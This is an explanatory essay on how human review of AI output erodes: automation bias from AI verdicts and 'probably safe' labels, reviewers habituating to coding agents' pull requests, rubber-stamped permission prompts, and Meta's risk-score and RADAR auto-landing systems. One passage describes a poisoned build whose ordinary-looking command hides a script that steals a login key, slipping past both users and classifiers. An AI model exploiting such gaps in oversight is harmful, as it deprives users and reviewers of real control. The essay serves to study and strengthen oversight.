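The AI was right more often when its confidence was higher, so the researchers accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. On the full set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%.

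### The same evidence, with and without a conclusion

For the main experiment, the researchers divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72 each. One group worked without the AI. Another saw only its search results, and a third also saw the selected quotations. Six groups saw combinations of the verdict, the confidence, and the evidence with the AI's reasoning. The last group saw two complete outputs side by side, one for the sentence being accurate and one against.

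Participants who received any kind of help were told in a tutorial that the assistant was still learning and made mistakes. The box containing its output repeated the warning, and each verdict came with the words "could be incorrect".

| What participants saw | Correct on all 280 sentences | Correct when the AI was right (about 169) | Correct when the AI was wrong (about 111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
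| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(A chart caption in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but only the 67.3% in its statistics fits the other two figures in that row. The 45% is worked out from the rest of its row.)

Search results with evidence were the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. They improved accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, participants did much worse than people with no help.

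The last two groups in the table saw the same kind of evidence, but one also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning. When the AI was wrong, that group's accuracy in judging sentences was about 19 percentage points lower. Jain and colleagues point out that the AI could reach a wrong verdict from sound evidence, and that someone who saw only the quotations could then still work out the right answer. Participants who also saw the AI's reasoning could have done the same, but many evidently accepted its reading.

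Every kind of help made the fact-checkers slower than working alone, so saving time was not why they accepted the verdict. Developers who started from an automated code review also took longer.

The two less directive displays did not significantly change accuracy compared with working alone. People were right 68.7% of the time with only search results and 64.9% of the time with two opposing arguments. The opposing arguments were twice as long as any other display, so people may have stopped reading them.

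*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) got better results with a shorter list of alternatives. When the AI was unsure about a question, people saw its two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong, although 61% still adopted its wrong suggestion. Showing two answers would not help with a safety label, because reviewers already know that the only options are "safe" and "harmful".

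### Reasons can replace checking

Other recent experiments have produced different results on how much harm explanations do. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-written answers against a document. They worked faster when they also had retrieved passages or an AI explanation, but those given explanations relied more on the answers and were worse at spotting wrong ones.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people given an explanation for an AI's verdict checked the evidence less but did not clearly make more errors. They showed 208 crowd workers an AI's verdict on eight claims, with two pieces of evidence they could click to open. Of the participants given no explanation, 83% opened every piece of evidence, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups given one. All groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates, between 32% and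 39% of the time.

Warren's participants could choose "do more research" instead of saying whether the claim was true, which may have protected them from wrong verdicts they had not checked. They also opened the evidence far more often than people in earlier studies, who followed links to outside sources 10% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues had put the evidence inside the same window. This suggests that reviewers are more likely to check a "probably safe" label when the relevant code is already on the screen.

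In code review, a tool could give evidence without a verdict by showing the output of particular tests or the other parts of the program that use the changed code. In the invented shop example, it could show the colleague the other pages that handle customers' orders. Those pages all check permissions, so the colleague might notice that the new one does not.

But a "probably safe" label is harder to support with evidence than a factual claim, because no single excerpt can show that several hundred lines of code are harmless in the way that one quotation can settle whether strawberries contain vitamin C. The software also selects which evidence people see. Jain's team used a program to confirm that every quotation came word for word from a web page. A team checking an agent's work could similarly show the recorded output of a test instead of a model's description of it.

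### What "probably" adds to "safe"

The label "probably safe" combines a verdict with a level of confidence. Jain and colleagues tested verdicts alone and verdicts with a confidence level, such as "low (65%)". When the AI was wrong, people who saw both did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw only the verdict also did worse, but not significantly.

A "safe" label may do as much harm as a "probably safe" one. In the statistical model, the estimated loss was nearly nine percentage points for a verdict with a confidence, and from about four to just over eight points for the displays whose loss was not statistically significant, including the verdict alone. Nobody tested the two labels against each other, and a difference this small could easily be chance. Among people who also saw the evidence and reasoning, adding the confidence slightly reduced the harm, if anything.

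The AI's confidence was low throughout this comparison, because the 280 sentences were the ones it was least sure about. Although participants saw that the AI was little better than chance, its wrong verdicts still moved them away from the right answer. A triage tool would put "probably safe" on changes it was much surer about, and people would probably follow it more. In Warren's experiment, participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below.

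A more confident AI is also right more often, which affects people's average accuracy. Compared with evidence alone, showing reasoning and a verdict raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a better AI, that display would give higher average accuracy than evidence alone once the AI was right about three quarters of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

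*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that the AI outperformed unaided reviewers on every legal requirement they had to check. Reviewers who had its help followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the help than they lost.

"Probably safe" labels could therefore raise a software team's share of correct decisions and still lead it to approve more of the harmful changes that were wrongly labeled safe. Most changes are harmless, so agreeing with the label is nearly always correct, and the overall share of correct decisions barely reflects the few cases where agreeing does damage.

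### Do warnings help?

The warnings did not prevent the harm, and the experiment can't show whether they reduced it, because all of Jain's assisted participants got them. Experiments that withheld warnings from some participants have had mixed results.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, advice attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the advice carried the standard warning and 15.3% of the time when it did not. Students in both groups followed the advice so rarely that the warning could do little to reduce how often they followed it, and the data are compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction.

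*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a disclaimer in two tasks with 400 people, and it did help in one. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, people who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own answer 56% of the time with the disclaimer and 44% without it. They accepted good advice at least as often with the disclaimer as without it, so it made them more selective rather than just more suspicious. In the other task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, the disclaimer did not significantly improve how well people told good advice from bad.

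Everyone in that experiment answered each question before seeing the advice, and answering first may itself make people harder to sway. They also saw the disclaimer only four times, while a reviewer could see the same line on dozens of changes a week. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore the disclaimer with repetition.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Describing where an AI tends to fail looks more promising, though few studies have tested it. In one study that the review discusses, such descriptions helped people find the AI's errors in three kinds of task.

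For code, a specific warning might be that the triage often overlooks missing permission checks, which would give reviewers something to look for. Most programmers who missed silent defects in the coding-agent experiment had done some checking, but they reran the example or asked the agent a vague question. A general warning such as "This could be wrong" does not help them choose a better test. However, people given a list of known weaknesses might check only what is on it.

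Longer training does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors still reasoned significantly worse than those given correct advice. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show how much the course helped.

### Payment and practice

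Jain and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus slightly raised unaided people's accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, from 61% to 67%. But people who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than people without help. Skitka's students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy, so having to justify a decision may work better than being paid to get it right.

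In a later round, with people who had more practice at fact-checking, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67% to 74%. Evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered it overall from 74.1% to 70.0%. Because these people knew more, the AI had less to add and its mistakes reduced their accuracy more.

Skilled code reviewers may be in the same position, at least on changes where the triage is no better than they are. A company that tests its labels on new staff could get a favourable result that does not hold for its senior engineers. However, people could take part in more than one condition in the later round, so its groups were less cleanly separated than the original ten.

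### The mistakes that nobody checked

Sending only the uncertain sentences to people improved accuracy. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the full set. The combined system reached 89.3% when unaided people judged the 280 uncertain sentences by majority vote, and 91.3% when people had the AI's evidence.

Some of that last increase may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In the later round, the combined system scored 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw the evidence. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the measured gain is a little larger than it would be on new sentences. Several people voted on each sentence, whereas many code changes have one reviewer. With one person per sentence, the main experiment's figures give a combined accuracy of about 88.7% without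 evidence and 89.6% with it.

At 91.3% accuracy, the combined system still made about 167 mistakes. Roughly 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences that no person checked because the AI was confident. Better displays and more careful people can't fix those mistakes. In code review, the equivalent errors are harmful changes that a triage clears with high confidence. The experiment does not show how well people would catch them if they saw the label and still had to decide. The raters were crowd workers, and the AI was a 2024 model. A current model might leave fewer cases on which people do better than it does.

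Routing can also change how people judge the cases they get. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians treating patients who were short of breath. An AI rated three possible causes for each patient. For one group, the software hid the ratings that were likely to be wrong and showed a message that it "defers to you".

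Clinicians in that group failed to give 42% of the needed treatments for the conditions with hidden ratings, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that a hidden rating did not count for or against a diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that either some clinicians still took it to mean that the patient did not have the condition, or the visible ratings drew their attention to other causes.

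Deferring had the opposite effect in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), where people classified images that an AI had found difficult. Those who were told that the AI had deferred, but not what its answer was, were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for those told nothing. The researchers believe the message made people concentrate harder because it implied that the image was difficult.

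The AI in that experiment withheld its whole answer, while the clinicians saw ratings for some conditions and not others. A pull request is more like the clinicians' cases because Copilot comments on some files and skips others. A reviewer could take the lack of comments on a skipped file as a sign that the file is safe.

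## Reviewers who approve agents' work month after month

Records of real code review can show what happens to reviewers who see mostly good work from an agent for months, which an afternoon's experiment can't. The records don't isolate the effect of a safety label, but they show people getting used to an agent, which is a rough guide to how people might get used to a label that is usually right.

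Two studies use the same public dataset, AIDev, but reach different conclusions. Li, Zhang and Hassan released AIDev with *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). The dataset contains more than 456,000 pull requests that coding agents submitted to 61,000 GitHub repositories.

### Approvals rose as reviewers gained experience

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. A review on GitHub can approve a change, request changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues compared each person's early reviews with their late ones.

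| | First tenth of a reviewer's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The table compares the start and end of the record, where the gap is widest. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving.

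The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that changes waited longer in a queue and that reviewers then spent less time actively reading them, but the data don't include reading time.

In the same repositories, reviewers' approval rate for human programmers' pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while their approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had simply grown more lenient would have approved more human work too.

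Comparing approval rates for agents' and people's work is a sensible check, but teams may have started giving routine jobs to agents and keeping the awkward ones for people. This would raise the approval rate for agents' work and lower the rate for people's work without any change in the reviewers. The typical size of agents' pull requests stayed the same, which is some evidence against this explanation, though a short change can be difficult. Only 26 reviewers had enough data to compare their own early and late months.

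### Developers without agents changed too

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they adopted agents, along with a control group of 228 developers from repositories where no agents were active. It subtracted the change among the controls from the change among the adopters, a method called difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical case where approval rose by seven points among adopters and six among controls, the method would attribute one point to agents.

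Adopters' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The controls' reviews did as well, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. The clearest effect associated with agents was 76.8% longer pull request descriptions. Testing also improved slightly.

The two conclusions differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Yu and colleagues compared agents' changes with human changes in the same projects, while Awan compared developers who had agents around them with developers who did not. Reviewers could have become more lenient towards agents without reviewing much differently overall.

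But some of the findings are hard to reconcile. Awan's controls became more permissive in projects without agents, whereas Yu and colleagues found that approval of human work fell. Reviews got faster in one study and arrived more than three times as late in the other. Different projects, or different ways of measuring speed, may explain this.

Awan's subtraction also removes any effect that AI had on everybody. Developers in repositories without agents may still have used AI assistants and submitted the code under their own names. If a large volume of such code made reviewers everywhere rush, Awan would have subtracted that effect as part of the wider trend. The result is good evidence that having agents in a project added little to the decline in scrutiny, but AI could still have contributed to it.

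### What fewer objections can mean

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, meaning that reviewers stop paying attention after many good experiences. They do so mainly because comments fell as approvals rose, and fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. They argue that if trust had merely caught up with the agents' quality, reviewers would have approved more but inspected the work just as deeply.

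A rising approval rate and fewer comments per review are weaker evidence of lax reviewing than they seem, because better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The two measures are also linked arithmetically, since an approval often has no comments while a comment-only review always has at least one. Suppose a reviewer used to leave two comment-only reviews on each pull request before approving it and now leaves one. The approval rate rises from one review in three to one in two, and comments per review fall, though every pull request still ends in approval. Either a lazier reviewer or an agent that needs less correction could produce this change.

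Requests for changes halved between the first and last tenth, from 112 per 1,000 reviews to 56, but neither study measured the faults that reviewers let through, so the drop doesn't show whether they missed more or fewer. At first, for example, 200 of every 1,000 changes might have been faulty, with reviewers requesting changes on the 112 they caught and missing 88. If the agents then halved their faults and reviewers stayed as careful, reviewers would catch 56 of 100 and miss 44. If the agents stayed the same and reviewers became half as good at catching faults, they would catch 56 of 200 and miss 144.

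### Longer reviews at hundreds of firms

Company records include some information about what happens after a merge. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed data from Jellyfish, a service companies use to track their engineers' work. The August version of their paper covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so the economists could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them or never did.

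Agents increased the number of pull requests by 23%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These results are the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, and are hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers approve by reflex.

A November update covers 655 firms up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that, in the updated data, pull requests rose by 35.7% after adoption and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Part of this was waiting, but active review also took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. Woodruff, who writes about software, had claimed two days earlier that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading the update.

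Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. If pull requests rose by about 36% while bug reports stayed level, reports per pull request fell by roughly a quarter. This is somewhat reassuring, but Woodruff notes that bug reports are very different from outages, and that firms that pay to have their engineering analysed are probably more disciplined than most.

Longer reviews don't prove a higher catch rate either. If reviewers write 39% more comments on changes with twice as many faults, they are finding a smaller share of the faults. More than four in five reviews (82.8%) came from someone who already knew the code, which should help with faults like the missing permission check in the invented shop. But a firm can't quickly hire more people with that knowledge.

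Pressure to shorten reviews will probably grow. Chen and Stratton's model, as Woodruff reports it, projects that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff fears that managers will respond by letting software approve more changes or by setting targets for time to merge. Either would shorten the time to approval, but so would real improvements in review, and a manager who looked only at approval times could not tell the difference.

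### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

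The company reached its goal. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of developers also grew, so total volume more than tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Because the volume of pull requests grew, these declines don't mean that people did less reviewing. The approximate figures below set the volume in early 2025 at 100.

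| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but there were 50% more reviewers, so each commented on only slightly more on average. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review, which they kept using, and most of the additional changes got a silent approval or no human review.

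Over the same period, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Of all these records, this one is the closest to the situation with an advisory label, and it fits the worry that people leave the reading to the software. But the volume of code tripled as the automated reviews arrived, so reviewers might have commented on a smaller share even without them. The company also began approving some changes automatically, which replaces the reviewer instead of advising one.

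Reviewers did not treat AI-written changes more leniently than others. He et al. compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, the AI-labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review. The comparison isn't random, since the company decided which changes to label. Still, the result fits Awan's account of a general decline better than the idea that reviewers are especially lenient towards agents.

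### Did quality suffer?

Teams often revert a change that causes trouble after merging, undoing it with another pull request. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and He and colleagues claim only that. A team reverts a change only after someone notices the damage, so reverts, like bug reports, reveal crashes more reliably than security holes.

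In the same records, however, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests of all kinds rose to 1.8 times. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not have the company's bug reports.

Even if quality held up, automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, the agents may have improved, or the reviews that people dropped may never have caught much. Each explanation has a different implication for a "probably safe" label. If the dropped reviews rarely caught anything, the label would be nearly harmless, because any scrutiny it discouraged would have caught little anyway.

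### Approving actions instead of code

Reviewers judge finished changes, but people who run an agent on their own computer may also have to approve individual actions as it works, such as deleting a file or running a command. Before each of these actions, the agent pauses at a permission prompt until the person answers. An agent can run hundreds of commands in one session, so someone who answers every prompt makes far more decisions than a code reviewer, and much faster.

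In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

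In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher, because people were reporting on themselves. But 76.6% said they checked more carefully when the agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts. A high rate alone doesn't show inattention, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. If users are paying attention, they should approve dangerous requests less often. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, paid testers let through about 86% of the clearly dangerous ones. If the two figures are roughly comparable, obvious danger lowered the approval rate by only about seven points. The testers had less to lose than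 people working on their own files, so the difference among actual users may be larger.

Reading more carefully would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to build a project containing a malicious component. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but when the command runs, a hidden script copies the user's login key and changes the computer's settings. The prompt looks like those for the many harmless builds the user has approved before, so even a careful user would approve it.

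Permission prompts contain so little information that people have little reason to study them, and they appear so often that studying each one would be exhausting. According to Zhong and colleagues, users often respond by approving everything blindly or by switching the prompts off, which is known as "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). These users remain formally responsible for the agent's actions but no longer know what those actions are.

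### When software answers the prompts

Companies have responded by letting software answer the prompts, as Claude Code's auto mode now does by default. Auto mode missed only 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so frequent prompts are hard to defend as the better safeguard.

The 11% figure is for plainly dangerous commands. A classifier could do much worse on the poisoned build, where the command looks ordinary and the harm depends on a script inside the project. Users also know what they wanted the agent to do, which the software can only infer. This matters because deleting a folder may be right in one session and disastrous in another. Two-thirds of Salerno's respondents (67.3%) said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task.

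A sensible division of labour would have people review only the few actions whose approval depends on their intentions. With fewer interruptions, they might pay more attention to each one, although Yan found no sign of better decisions in an experiment with cleared actions. Current products don't divide the work very finely. Salerno and colleagues cite Michael and Roesner's comparison of five commercial agents, in which users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions that they could not inspect or control very well.

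Automatic approval also changes what a later code reviewer can assume. A colleague who opens the pull request may think the developer watched the agent work, when software approved every step. The developer may have checked less carefully because a colleague would review the result.

### Habit, justified trust or too much work

Reviewers could give agents' work less scrutiny because they have stopped paying attention, because the agents have proved reliable, or because there is too much to review. If reviewers have stopped paying attention out of habit, scrutiny should fall as uneventful approvals accumulate, whatever the quality of the work. If their trust is justified, scrutiny should depend on the quality of each agent's work. If the cause is workload, scrutiny should fall as the queue grows and recover when it shrinks.

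Yu and colleagues found some evidence that habit explains the rise in approval. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by between 8.7 and 9.8 points for Copilot, Codex and Devin, so the improvement of a single agent can't explain it. Approval also followed a person's own experience more closely than the calendar date. But all the agents received updates during those months. Each reviewer also gained experience as time passed, and a median of 17 reviews per person left little data to separate the effect of experience from that of the date.

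Workload best explains what happened at He's company, where reviewers kept up their careful reviews and ran out of time for the rest. It also helps explain why Chen and Stratton found the opposite. The November update estimates that their firms moved much labour from coding to review, which rose by 43.4%, while He's company mostly closed the gap with automated review. The evidence for habit is strongest for permission prompts, where users themselves describe it and testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, which makes more sense as a remedy for habit than for an overlong queue.

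Some of the added trust is surely justified. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, and Awan's finding that descriptions are longer and testing is slightly better suggests that some pull requests now give reviewers more information. But experience teaches reviewers less about rare, serious harm than about ordinary mistakes. About one in six of the agents' Django changes that passed ordinary tests was wrong. At that rate, someone who reviews 17 changes has a 95% chance of encountering at least one wrong change, and so gets some idea of how good the agent is. If 2% of changes are harmful, as in the invented example of 1,000, the same reviewer has a 71% chance of encountering none. The reviewer would have to see about 150 changes before a complete absence of harmful ones became surprising, and then only if they could be relied on to recognise them. A few months of good work can therefore justify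 trusting an agent with everyday bugs, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the agent will one day leave every customer's orders open to download.

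## Meta's risk score for code changes

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has trained software on its past failures to produce a Diff Risk Score, an estimate of how likely a new code change is to cause another failure. Serious failures are too rare for any single reviewer to learn which changes cause them, but a company with hundreds of thousands of changes on record can try to learn this. Meta uses the score to assign an additional reader to some of the riskiest changes and to drop the requirement for a reader on many of the safest.

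### How the score works

Meta's engineers call a pull request a diff and say it "lands" when it merges. The score predicts whether a diff will cause a serious incident, for example by breaking a product's main function or creating a privacy, security or billing problem.

Meta first used such scores during code freezes, when it held back changes to avoid outages at times such as the winter holidays. Experts used to choose which files were too important to change during a freeze. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts' lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused incidents. A statistical model that held back the same number would have caught 60.8%. The model used facts such as how many files a change touched and whether those files had been involved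 in earlier incidents. In the first winter freeze with this model, 42% more changes landed than the year before and outages fell by 52%, though other improvements at Meta may have contributed.

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, then trained a language model on the code changes themselves, using 855,282 past changes, of which 1,981 had caused an incident. Specialists at Meta had investigated each incident and identified its cause. Each training example consisted of the change's title, the author's test plan and the altered code, followed by a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it had not. Because incidents were rare, the researchers adjusted the mix until one example in six ended in a 1. Given a new change, the model predicts the final digit, and the probability it assigns to a 1 is the risk score.

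That probability is not the real chance of an incident, partly because the training examples contained a far higher share of incidents than normal work does. Teams therefore use the score as a percentile. A change at the 95th percentile scores higher than 95% of other changes. In a test on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which caused incidents, the model ranked them as follows (the counts are calculated from the percentages that Abreu and colleagues report).

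| Group by risk score | Changes | Incidents | Changes per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,053 | 80 | about 110 |
| Next 5% | 9,053 | 49 | about 180 |
| Next 40% | 72,421 | 141 | about 510 |
| Safest 50% | 90,526 | 35 | about 2,600 |

The model is good at ranking changes by risk but poor at predicting whether any one change will cause an incident. About 99 in 100 of the changes it rated riskiest caused no incident, and nearly three quarters of all incidents came from outside that group.

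The training data also limit what a low score means. They begin in 2022, when Meta still required that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception" (Meta, 2022). The model therefore learned which changes cause incidents after a person has reviewed them. If reviewers reliably fixed some common mistake, changes that tend to contain it would look safe in the data, and the model would give them low scores. Those scores could be too low if people stopped reviewing such changes.

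The data, like reverts and bug reports, leave out harm that nobody noticed, so a change with a missing permission check could count as safe.

### An additional reader for risky changes

Meta (2025) counted 19 uses of its risk tools. In one, the review page for any change in the riskiest 5% shows a warning and highlights the suspicious lines. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested whether a stronger intervention would improve review of these changes.

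For five weeks, Meta randomly assigned 15,794 high-risk changes to the usual review process or a new one. In the new process, software added a reviewer chosen for familiarity with the files and the author. An author who tried to land the change without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one saw a warning dialog. The author could clear the warning by giving a reason for landing the change anyway or by adding a plan for switching the change off safely if it went wrong.

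| Outcome | Difference with the new process |
|---|---|
| Changes that the author abandoned | +13.09% |
| Changes whose final version was below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Comments of 200 characters or more | +9% |
| All comments | +6.18% |
| People commenting | +5.63% |
| Versions of the change | +4.89% |
| Time reviewers spent viewing the change | +0.97% |
| Time from publication to landing | +0.45% |
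| Rejections | No significant difference |

These are relative differences. If 20 in every 100 changes previously fell below the threshold, a rise of 9.56% would bring that number to about 22.

The trial probably doesn't measure the effect of the warning label. Paraspatki and colleagues describe the warning as an existing feature that the new process built on, and they say that control changes went through the standard process. Changes in both groups would then have carried the warning, so the differences would come from the additional reviewer and the dialog. But they never say this outright, and in places they credit the results partly to flagging the risk. If the control changes had no warning, the trial measured the combined effect of the warning, the reviewer and the dialog.

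Viewing time rose much less than comments did. If the viewing time figure covers all the reviewers of a change together, either the added reviewers looked only briefly or the others looked less because someone else was also reviewing. Reviewers may also have written more because they were expected to as part of the process.

A second trial suggests that the choice of additional reviewer matters. Engineers had complained that the software often picked people who didn't know the code well enough, so Paraspatki's team built a version that favoured people who had worked closely with the author and the files. They compared the two versions on 5,372 changes. With the new one, viewing time rose by 10.79%, which was only just statistically significant, and the recommended reviewers commented more, but final risk scores did not change.

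The drop in risk scores in the first trial is also hard to interpret, because the score is only the model's estimate of risk. A change that scored below the threshold no longer needed the additional approval, so authors had a reason to keep reworking their changes until the scores fell far enough. Some of that rework probably removed real faults, but splitting a change in two might also have lowered its score while leaving the fault in place.

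Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure incidents, and the trial was too small to detect a modest change in them. At the rate in the 2023 test, the 7,981 control changes would have caused about 70 incidents. Preventing one in ten would have meant seven fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also covered only flagged changes, so it can't show whether people looked less carefully at the unmarked 95%.

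### How RADAR lands a change without a reader

Meta has since dropped its rule that a person must review every change. DX's *What are code reviews even for* recounts that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that people reviewed within 24 hours fell. SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation, which reported that code changes to Meta's internal platforms were up by 220%.

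In May 2026 Meta described RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves and lands some code changes by itself. Suppose an agent following standard maintenance instructions deletes a function that is no longer used. RADAR first checks whether those instructions are eligible, which depends on how often earlier changes made under them caused trouble. Fixed rules then exclude some kinds of code, including open-source code and code subject to US financial reporting law.

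The next check is the risk score. In some parts of Meta, an AI-written change must be in the safest 20% to pass, or in the safest 50% if it came from instructions with a good safety record. An AI reviewer then reads the code for signs of safety, such as the removal of unused code, and signs of risk, such as a change to business rules that needs human judgment. The reviewer must be at least 8 out of 10 confident about every part of the change. A change that fails any check goes to a person.

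If the deletion passes, RADAR waits for a while before landing it. A person can reject it during that time, but nobody has to look at it. Daily limits also cap how many changes each set of instructions can produce.

Changes by human programmers go through a similar process, but by default only the safest 5% qualify. If a change passes, the author can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive the later review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

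Some mechanical changes skip most of this process. When a program makes the same simple replacement in thousands of files, people approve the program once, and its changes then land without an AI review or a risk check.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and landed more than 331,000 of them. DX reports that RADAR's changes were reverted about one third as often as others and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often.

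Meta also says that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by more than 330%. This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX takes the figure to mean 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%.

### Would a reviewer have caught anything?

RADAR chose these changes because they looked safe, and the comparison group contains the changes it rejected or never considered, so an incident rate one fiftieth as high does not prove that they needed no human reviewer. In the 2023 test, when people were supposed to review all changes, the safest half caused incidents at about one eighth the rate of the riskier half. RADAR selects much more narrowly than that. It also favours tidying up code over changing what the code does, and its AI reviewer rejects some of the bad changes that remain.

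Meta did not randomly assign changes to RADAR, so nobody knows how the same changes would have fared with a human reviewer. The published ratio would be the same even if a reviewer would have halved these changes' incident rate, from one fiftieth to one hundredth of the rate for other changes. Meta could find out by having human reviewers check a random sample of RADAR-approved changes before they land, and recording what the reviewers find.

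The ratios also count every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not land. Some of those may never have landed, in which case they could not have caused an incident or needed reverting. The rates for the changes that RADAR landed could therefore be somewhat higher.

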